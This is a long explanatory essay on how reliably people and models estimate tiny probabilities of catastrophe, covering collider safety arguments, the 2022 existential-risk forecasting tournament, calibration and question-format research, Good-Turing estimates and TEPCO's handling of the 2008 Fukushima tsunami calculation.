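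According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the bomb's designers missed that fast neutrons from fusion can break lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so the supposedly inert part of the fuel supplied extra tritium. Lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when a neutron hits it, though Ord and colleagues call this reaction a decay. If the prediction was otherwise right, the overlooked reaction accounted for more than half of the energy released.

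The designers understood nuclear reactions in general but left one out of their model. Including it might not have corrected the error, because data on it were poor. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes one of the first peer-reviewed papers on the subject, published on the day of the test. That paper put the rate at which fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7 at about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways this can happen. Los Alamos studied the reactions further after the tests and had a new estimate by July, based mostly on existing measurements.

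Most of the information needed to find the Castle Bravo error was available before the explosion. The designers were experts who knew a mistake could be dangerous, so the case is a better guide to safety reports than errors in routine work are.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody keeps statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though such mistakes can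 kill. Ord and colleagues concluded that one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable estimate for risk assessors.

These figures are only a rough guide to physics. A paper is retracted only if somebody notices the flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate. But many rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and a collider safety report gets more checking than an ordinary paper.

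The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, but their comparison omits the chance of disaster if the argument contains an error. Multiplying 0.3 per cent by that chance gives more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the chance is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

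The RHIC reports contained a flaw. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running, that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They would therefore see a perfect safety record even if collisions often destroyed planets. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Their objection is strongest against the argument about empty space, because nobody could survive its collapse. It matters less for the supernova argument, because astronomers could have seen other stars explode.

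### Black holes at the LHC

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for the LHC's safety changed several times before the machine started. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists predict but have never observed in a black hole. A prominent theorist questioned that prediction in 2004, and CERN commissioned new work.

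The result was a three-part argument in Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They first argue that the black holes would decay. Several independent derivations support Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate, and quantum mechanics generally allows a heavy object to decay unless a conservation law prevents it. Giddings and Mangano know of no such law for these black holes, which should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

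They then suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would begin with an electric charge, which would slow them as they passed through matter. Cosmic rays would already have made many such black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth or, if heavier, the Sun. Both have survived for billions of years. This argument would fail only if the black holes lost their charge. But that loss relies on quantum principles like those behind Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not emit Hawking radiation, or the reverse.

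Finally, they suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral, and calculate how fast one would grow inside the Earth. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from a stronger short-range form to its familiar form. If this crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would destroy white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, far more quickly than they would destroy the Earth. But astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Together the two ranges cover every possible crossover distance, so none would make the LHC dangerous and still let white dwarfs last that long.

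Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each part is a backup if the earlier ones fail. If each part had a one in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that invalidates all three parts, such as a wrong assumption about how high-energy collisions work. The chance of total failure is then about 1 in 10,000, and a fourth argument that shares the assumption would hardly lower it. Kent similarly points out that the evidence from the Moon and stars used for RHIC also relies on theory, so it might fail if the theory does.

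In the second part of the LHC argument, though, the connection strengthens the case for safety. If Hawking radiation fails because physicists have misunderstood quantum theory, the process that removes charge from black holes may well fail too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would be evidence against any danger.

Independent reviewers are also scarce. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own theory division, and that about half of the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Ord and colleagues recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. A court might have provided an outside review, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), no lawsuit over the LHC got past questions of jurisdiction.

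### How much doubt the LHC could afford

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the risk that society might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, in a world that then had 6.5 billion people, the probability of destroying the Earth must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The product P(X|not A) P(not A) must also be below that figure. Even if the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flaw, must be below 0.15 per cent.

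They considered it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and wrote that the safety report should not be treated as final. But there is a reasonable case for a low figure. For a disaster to happen, extra dimensions would have to make it possible for the LHC to produce black holes, and the black holes would have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. An arithmetic error about white dwarfs would not make any of the first three conditions more likely. Similarly, Jaffe and colleagues say of RHIC that the assumptions that invalidate the evidence from the Moon and stars do not make a dangerous strangelet easier to produce.

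If each of the four conditions had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, P(X|not A) would be 1 in 10,000, well within the limit. The total risk would still be one in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths, which Kent would not call negligible. Kent compares collider risks with British rules on radioactive waste and argues that a consistent policy would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

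The LHC's years of operation can't rule out a dangerous black hole, because one could take much longer to destroy the Earth. If space has two extra dimensions, Giddings and Mangano calculate that a black hole's growth inside the Earth would take at least tens of thousands of years.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2010, using an election forecast. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, while the confidence outside it also has to allow for bugs in the program, bad polls and mistakes by the statistician, all much more common than one in a billion. If one such model in 100 is useless, and the candidate favoured by a useless model wins half the time, a reader who knows nothing else about the election should be about 99.5 per cent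 confident that the incumbent will win.

Physicists too quote probabilities that hold only if an argument is correct. Johnson reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes at the LHC. The figure holds only if the calculations about cosmic rays and white dwarfs are right, and the chance of an error in them is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

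Not every tiny probability needs correcting for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a lottery sells ten million tickets and draws one winner, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the draw is unfair. Unless a buyer has inside information, they have no reason to think that a faulty machine or a dishonest official favours their ticket. Their chance of winning an unfair draw is therefore also one in ten million, and so is their overall chance. An unfair draw cannot make every ticket more likely to win, because there is only one prize.

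Learning that a lottery is unfair leaves the buyer's estimate where it was, while learning that a safety argument is flawed may leave the reader with no good reason to expect one in a billion. For the same reason, Ord and colleagues do not conclude that all probabilities below one in a million are unreliable. (Whether people can judge such small probabilities at all is a separate question.)

### Objections to the correction

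A flaw in a safety report could mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. If half of all possible flaws mean that the risk is zero and half mean that it is one in 1,000, the average risk given a flaw is one in 2,000. This answers the objection when the reported risk is a best estimate. A deliberately pessimistic bound is set above the best estimate, so it may still hold despite a small error.

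Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. Some physicists similarly joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the LHC's critics had in mind a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had proposed. The objection fails against colliders, but it shows that the method needs a standard for what counts as a plausible mechanism, which the formula does not provide.

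The method also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which may be flawed. They suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their argument is wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value. The risk in their example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the reported risk.

The value of P(X|not A) is harder to defend because it is a guess. In the worked example, changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the answer from one in a million to two in a billion, which removes almost all of the correction. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what value to use, so they ask how low the probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. This identifies what someone would have to believe to accept the risk, but doesn't establish whether that belief is true.

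People can also come to trust a made-up number. Kent writes that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said scientists had put the chance of a bomb setting off a global catastrophe at slightly under three in a million. The scientific analysis of that danger contained no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later suggested that Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too high.

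The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection in 2025, in a dispute about the value of protecting the far future. He objected that people defend an implausible claim by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1 per cent, and then appealing to the enormous stakes. Someone could use the same method to defend an invented claim, such as that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. Most such claims must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. If at most one of a million rival predictions can be true, they cannot each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true.

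Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers whom Thorstad criticises, replies that the mistake is to rely on one favoured model and ignore the rest. A model that deserves only 1 per cent confidence can still matter if it implies very high stakes. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and a safety report makes this mistake if it ignores the chance that its own risk calculation is wrong. But the claim that a particular model deserves 1 per cent confidence needs support beyond this arithmetic.

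Thorstad's objection therefore applies whenever the value of P(X|not A) is chosen only because it sounds modest. It has less force where there is independent evidence of a mechanism. The 2001 papers on extra dimensions gave physicists a reason to examine black holes at the LHC, and the list of further conditions gave them something to estimate. Without such evidence, the formula can still show that a figure of one in a billion is unreliable, but it can't provide a better one. Anyone who has to act then has to look for precautions that don't depend on the exact figure.

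## Forecasting tournaments: how well people judge very small probabilities

Ord and colleagues' formula includes the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which someone has to estimate by judgment. Forecasting tournaments test this kind of judgment by asking many people for the probabilities of future events and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered the greatest dangers to humanity.

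### What the participants predicted

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the tournament. The superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years, and the experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they also offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what the other participants would say.

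In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The totals in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Readers discussed the figures for individual causes in the comments below that post.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
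|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As ratios, the two gaps on extinction are almost equal, with the experts' probability about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

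The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Why so few changed their minds

The two groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, such as extinction caused by AI. The organisers had expected debate to bring the groups' views closer together.

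Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

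Some participants blamed the deadlock on the format. They debated in written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the question in the meantime. The format may explain part of the deadlock, but not why people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general view of how fragile the world is may have shaped all three estimates.

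### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The largest surprises concerned AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Language models also scored higher than expected on three standard tests. Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3 per cent on MATH (competition problems), 7.2 per cent on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1 per cent on QuALITY (reading comprehension). Experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, respectively.

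The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. This makes them much weaker evidence that either group is badly calibrated.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change. The Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events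 that did not happen. Such a rule scores well on questions about rare events unless one of those events occurs.

The Institute also found no clear relation between accuracy on these questions and views on extinction, so the results do little to show whether 1 per cent or 6 per cent is the better estimate. The next group of questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The answers to many other near-term questions cannot show which group is right about 2100 because, as Morris notes, the two groups made similar forecasts on them.

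### Why forecasts below 1 per cent are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to each of many events whose true probability is 1 per cent. If the events are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes about 300 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one event. For events with a true probability of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000.

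One event in 300 questions would not reveal the forecaster's error either. The chance of exactly one event is 15 per cent if the true probability is 1 per cent and 22 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so this result slightly favours the estimate of 0.1 per cent, even when it is too low by a factor of ten.

The choice of score matters too. On the Brier score, the expected cost of stating p when the truth is q is (p − q)², which here is 0.009², or about 0.00008 per question. On the logarithmic score the expected cost is

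q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which comes to 0.014 nats, the unit of the score when it uses natural logarithms. Stating 60 per cent when the truth is 70 per cent costs 0.01 on the Brier score and 0.022 nats on the logarithmic score. The Brier score therefore treats this ordinary error as more than 100 times as bad as the tenfold error in the tail, while the logarithmic score treats it as about one and a half times as bad.

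Even the logarithmic score needs a lot of data. If a second forecaster correctly says 1 per cent on the same questions, that forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after roughly 1,100 questions, compared with about 2,000 on the Brier score. Scoring only the cases in which the event happened would not solve this, because it would reward people who always predict disaster.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of four extinction questions from the 2022 tournament, found that 3 to 6 per cent of the answers were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, but this is no deterrent when nobody would survive to apply it. As with the colliders' safety record, only survivors can check the forecasts, so the lowest one always looks best. *Improving Judgments of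 Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies two further problems: feedback comes slowly, and it is hard to find near-term events that indicate the long-run outcome.

### What earlier tournaments tested

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 per cent sure of the outcome they thought most likely and right 63.3 per cent of the time. An hour of training in probability cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those working in teams.

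Calibration was worse at the extreme. People said they were certain in 7.8 per cent of forecasts, but those forecasts came true only 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for forecasts made with 95 per cent confidence. An outcome that people had given zero probability therefore happened in about one in six of the certain forecasts. These errors made up about 1.2 per cent of all forecasts, and each would have had an infinite logarithmic score. Many came from bold forecasts made soon after a question opened.

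IARPA chose questions about events that its experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Taleb and several co-authors argued in 2022 that success on such questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting tail events, and called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the programme had never tried to estimate the tail. They agreed that nobody had tested whether its methods work there, and saw statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

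Approximate curves for ordinary forecasters and superforecasters illustrate the trade-off between catching threats and raising false alarms. To catch half of all real threats, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms in 31 per cent of harmless cases, and superforecasters in only 16 per cent. Skill makes little difference, however, if a government wants to catch almost every threat. To catch 99 per cent, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms in 96 per cent of harmless cases, and superforecasters in 90 per cent.

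Tetlock and colleagues answer that such a government still has to decide which threats to take seriously, because it cannot afford to prepare fully for all of them. That decision involves judging probabilities, even if nobody writes down a number. They ask what an American president would have done differently in 2019 after raising the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent. This is a good argument for trying to improve estimates of small probabilities, but it is not evidence that anyone can judge them well.

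In laboratory experiments, people have been overconfident when they gave extreme odds. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time, which would justify odds of only 9 to 1. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration helped somewhat, but answers given odds of 50 to 1 or more were still right only 83 per cent of the time.

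### Percentages and "1 in X"

The wording of a question can change people's estimates of a small probability by far more than any of these errors. In one survey, the Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X" after showing them ten examples, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction through AI, the median fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

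The survey introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. People who answer in percentages may settle on a number between 1 and 99, and people who have read about lightning may look for something rarer. One of the Institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because many experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal. If the format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 100, their 1 per cent would become 1 in 10,000.

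Other formats produce large differences without any examples. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with diabetes would die of it, and the typical answer was 487. Another estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and its answers implied 52 deaths per 100,000. A third was told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors, and its answers implied 5,666. The actual figure was 800.

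Format also affects how people read a probability. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), "1 in 20 people" generally seems riskier to readers than "5%". This may help explain the survey results, since a person with a vague sense that extinction is very unlikely would need a smaller probability to express it as "1 in X". The article recommends frequencies for risks below 1 per cent, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X.

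People overestimate some risks and underestimate others. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Botulism, a kind of food poisoning, killed about two Americans a year, but the typical estimate was 183. Morris writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. The Institute therefore planned to test whether good forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true values. It also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike.

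### Causes missing from the list

All of these questions name the event. A forecaster may also have to judge the chance of an event nobody has named, and a well-known 1978 experiment suggests that people do this badly. Slovic and colleagues showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students divided 100 failures among the seven.

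Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned them that the list was probably incomplete. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned the whole share of those branches to "other". The experimenters repeated one version with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", short tree | "Other", if fully adjusted |
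|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share to "other" in the first version and 28 per cent in the second, and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics moved about 41 per cent, which is better but still far too little. The difference could be partly chance, because only 16 mechanics saw the short tree.

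The participants' judgments could be defended if they trusted whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this by varying how credible the cover story was. The results pointed instead to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. Disagreement about which branch a cause belonged to added to the problem.

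Whoever draws up the list therefore strongly influences the answers. In the original experiment, published as *Fault trees*, participants also judged a branch more important when the experimenters split it into two. A forecaster who lists four ways for a war to begin and one way for peace to hold may raise the estimated chance of war without adding any evidence.

Tournaments deal with the problem by offering options that cover every outcome. A question about Taiwan's 2012 presidential election offered the two main candidates and "neither", and IARPA forecasters had to give probabilities that added up to 100 per cent. Moore and colleagues say that considering every outcome improves calibration. "Neither" is a catch-all hypothesis, and it works well here because anyone can tell afterwards whether it came true. A broader catch-all, such as "some other cause of extinction", is harder to use,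 partly because it is unclear what evidence to expect if it is true.

In the 2022 forecasts, the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent to extinction through AI, 0.074 per cent to nuclear war and 0.01 per cent to engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of the 1 per cent total. The remainder leaves room for other causes, but it is not an estimate of their probability, because medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

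### Estimating the chance of something new

When there is a log of past incidents, the Good-Turing estimate gives a figure for the catch-all that does not depend on anybody's imagination. Suppose a chemical plant has logged 200 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the log is

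(number of kinds seen once) / (number of incidents) = 12/200 = 6 per cent.

To see why, imagine removing one incident from the log and checking whether the other 199 include any of the same kind. If you do this for each incident in turn, you will find no match 12 times out of 200, once for each kind that appears only once. The number of kinds seen once is therefore a guide to how often new kinds have been turning up.

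Statisticians have used the method for words in a text and, in Sridharan and Johnson's explanation, for balls of unknown colours in an urn. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, describe the estimate as nearly unbiased and derive a confidence interval for the true value. With 200 incidents, the typical error is at most about 5.5 percentage points, so the example's 6 per cent is only a rough figure.

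The method assumes that incidents are independent and that their causes stay the same. If the plant installs a new reactor, the old log may be a poor guide to what can go wrong with it. The answer also depends on how finely the plant sorts its incidents, so it should fix its categories before it counts. Sorting leaks by valve, for example, will produce many more kinds that appear only once than filing every leak under "leak".

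The 6 per cent figure does not measure how bad the new incident will be. The formula uses only the number of incidents of each kind, so a jammed door and an explosion count equally. The figure is also a chance per incident, not per year. If the plant has 20 incidents a year, about 1.2 of them should be of new kinds, and most of those may be trivial. Estimating the risk of a disaster also requires the chance that an incident of an unknown kind is severe, and the log contains no examples from which to estimate that.

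### Low probabilities from AI forecasters

The form of the question may also matter when researchers ask language models for forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested instructions based on research into human judgment, such as a warning against anchoring on initial values. The models had to give a probability between 0 and 100 per cent, the format that produced the higher answers in the Institute's survey.

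*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking a language model for several estimates instead of one does not always reduce bias. In some of its tests, the model could choose only from eight evenly spaced values between 0 and 100 per cent. The smallest value above zero was 14.29 per cent, so the model would have to report a 1 per cent risk as either zero or at least 14 times its actual size.

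Another approach is to correct the forecast afterwards. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, note that language models often state overconfident probabilities. They trained a small language model to read a question and a larger model's forecast, then return a range of plausible probabilities. The mean of that range becomes the corrected forecast. They trained the small model on the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts. It cannot learn how wide the range should be from outcomes alone, because the logarithmic score depends only on the mean.

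On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, the corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from older correction methods or from models trained specifically to forecast. The test used 1,614 questions that closed between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended.

This is good evidence about calibration over the whole range, but weak evidence about probabilities below 1 per cent. If a tenth of the test questions had a true probability of 1 per cent, we would expect fewer than two of those events to happen. The human forecasts from Metaculus came in 100 one-point bins, so the model could not learn from them to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.9 per cent. Expected calibration error, one of the measures, is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that gave 0.1 per cent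 for every event with a true probability of 1 per cent would understate each of those risks tenfold, but this would add at most 0.9 percentage points to the error.

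## Sea defences at Fukushima and on the Thames: deciding when the hazard model may be wrong

An engineer designing a sea wall has to choose its height even if the records are too short to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one. The engineer can design for the largest flood that a trusted model produces, or spend extra money in case the model is wrong. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) took the first approach at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, and the planners of London's tidal defences took the second.

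### The 15.7-metre calculation

Reactors 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 10 metres above the local harbour datum, and their seawater pumps stood at 4 metres. TEPCO had designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and raised that figure to 6.1 metres in 2009 after updating its tide and seabed data. These figures come from a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025, available from Courts of Japan.

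TEPCO used a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. An engineer takes a large historical tsunami, finds the fault movement that best explains the heights it reached, varies that movement within reasonable limits and keeps the worst result for the site. The method included no earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima, where there was no record of a tsunami of the kind the method starts from.

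In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, took a different view. It counted three large "tsunami earthquakes" in 400 years along the whole trench, from northern Honshu to the waters off Tokyo, and judged that the next could happen anywhere along it. If such earthquakes strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − exp(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 20 per cent.

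The government body put the chance at about 6 per cent for any particular stretch about 200 kilometres long, such as the one off Fukushima.

In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary combined the two. It took the fault model of an 1896 earthquake that struck further north, moved it to the trench off Fukushima and applied the engineers' method. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and was 5.7 metres deep on the ground where the reactors stood. Directly in front of reactors 1 to 4 it reached only 9.3 metres.

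The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres around most of the main buildings, where the water was 4 to 5 metres deep, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. The flooding cut off the power that the cooling systems needed, and three reactors melted down.

The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, while the 2008 calculation had assumed about 8.2. The calculation still predicted a flood of about the right depth at the reactors, deep enough to lead to a meltdown whatever earthquake caused it. The company had kept this prediction out of the design.

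### Why TEPCO set the result aside

On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers presented the figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division. According to the High Court, everyone from the other departments was astonished. The engineers said that TEPCO would need a wall about 10 metres high on top of the 10-metre ground to keep the water out. In July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, which would take about three years. Until then, TEPCO would keep using the 2002 method.

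Muto had some grounds for doubt. The government body had given no detailed geological evidence that the trench was alike along its whole length. It had given its own estimates of where and how often these earthquakes would happen a C on a scale from A to D. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office had wanted to hold the assessment back, and before publication they got a warning about the shortage of data added to its preface. After the accident, a TEPCO spokesman said that the 2008 analysis had assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models" (*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, Nuclear Engineering International).

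The engineers who wanted to use the assessment were not convinced by it either. They expected the regulator's reviewers to insist on it in a safety review already under way. One told Muto that science could not rule the earthquake out, but none of them thought such a tsunami was imminent.

TEPCO also had a probability estimate from 2004, when the subsidiary put the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000. The subsidiary used a logic tree, a diagram that splits a calculation wherever experts disagree and gives each branch a weight. Two branches had equal weight, one allowing tsunami earthquakes only where they had already happened and the other allowing them anywhere along the trench. When the engineers' society surveyed six seismologists, two were certain of the second view, two gave it 50 per cent and two gave it 30 per cent.

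This disagreement affected the answer less than other parts of the calculation did. If the first branch adds almost nothing at Fukushima, moving all the weight to the second branch only doubles the probability. In late March 2011, TEPCO received a second analysis that used a newer method. It put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at slightly under 1 in 10,000 a year, about ten times the earlier figure.

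There were other warnings. A new model of the tsunami of 869 gave heights below 10 metres at the plant, but varying the model's details in the usual way would probably have added 20 to 30 per cent. At a management meeting in February 2009, a department head remarked that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked who they were or why they thought so.

Outside reviewers have blamed TEPCO's habits as well as its science. In a 2012 report cited by International House of Japan (2026), the American nuclear industry's safety institute said that TEPCO might have coped better with the tsunami if its staff had been used to challenging assumptions. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the design earthquake for this part of Japan was a gross underestimate.

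### The court rulings of 2025

Two Japanese courts decided in 2025 that TEPCO's former managers were not legally responsible for the disaster. On 5 March the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence causing death and injury. It agreed with the lower court that the government assessment did not make a tsunami above 10 metres a "realistic possibility".

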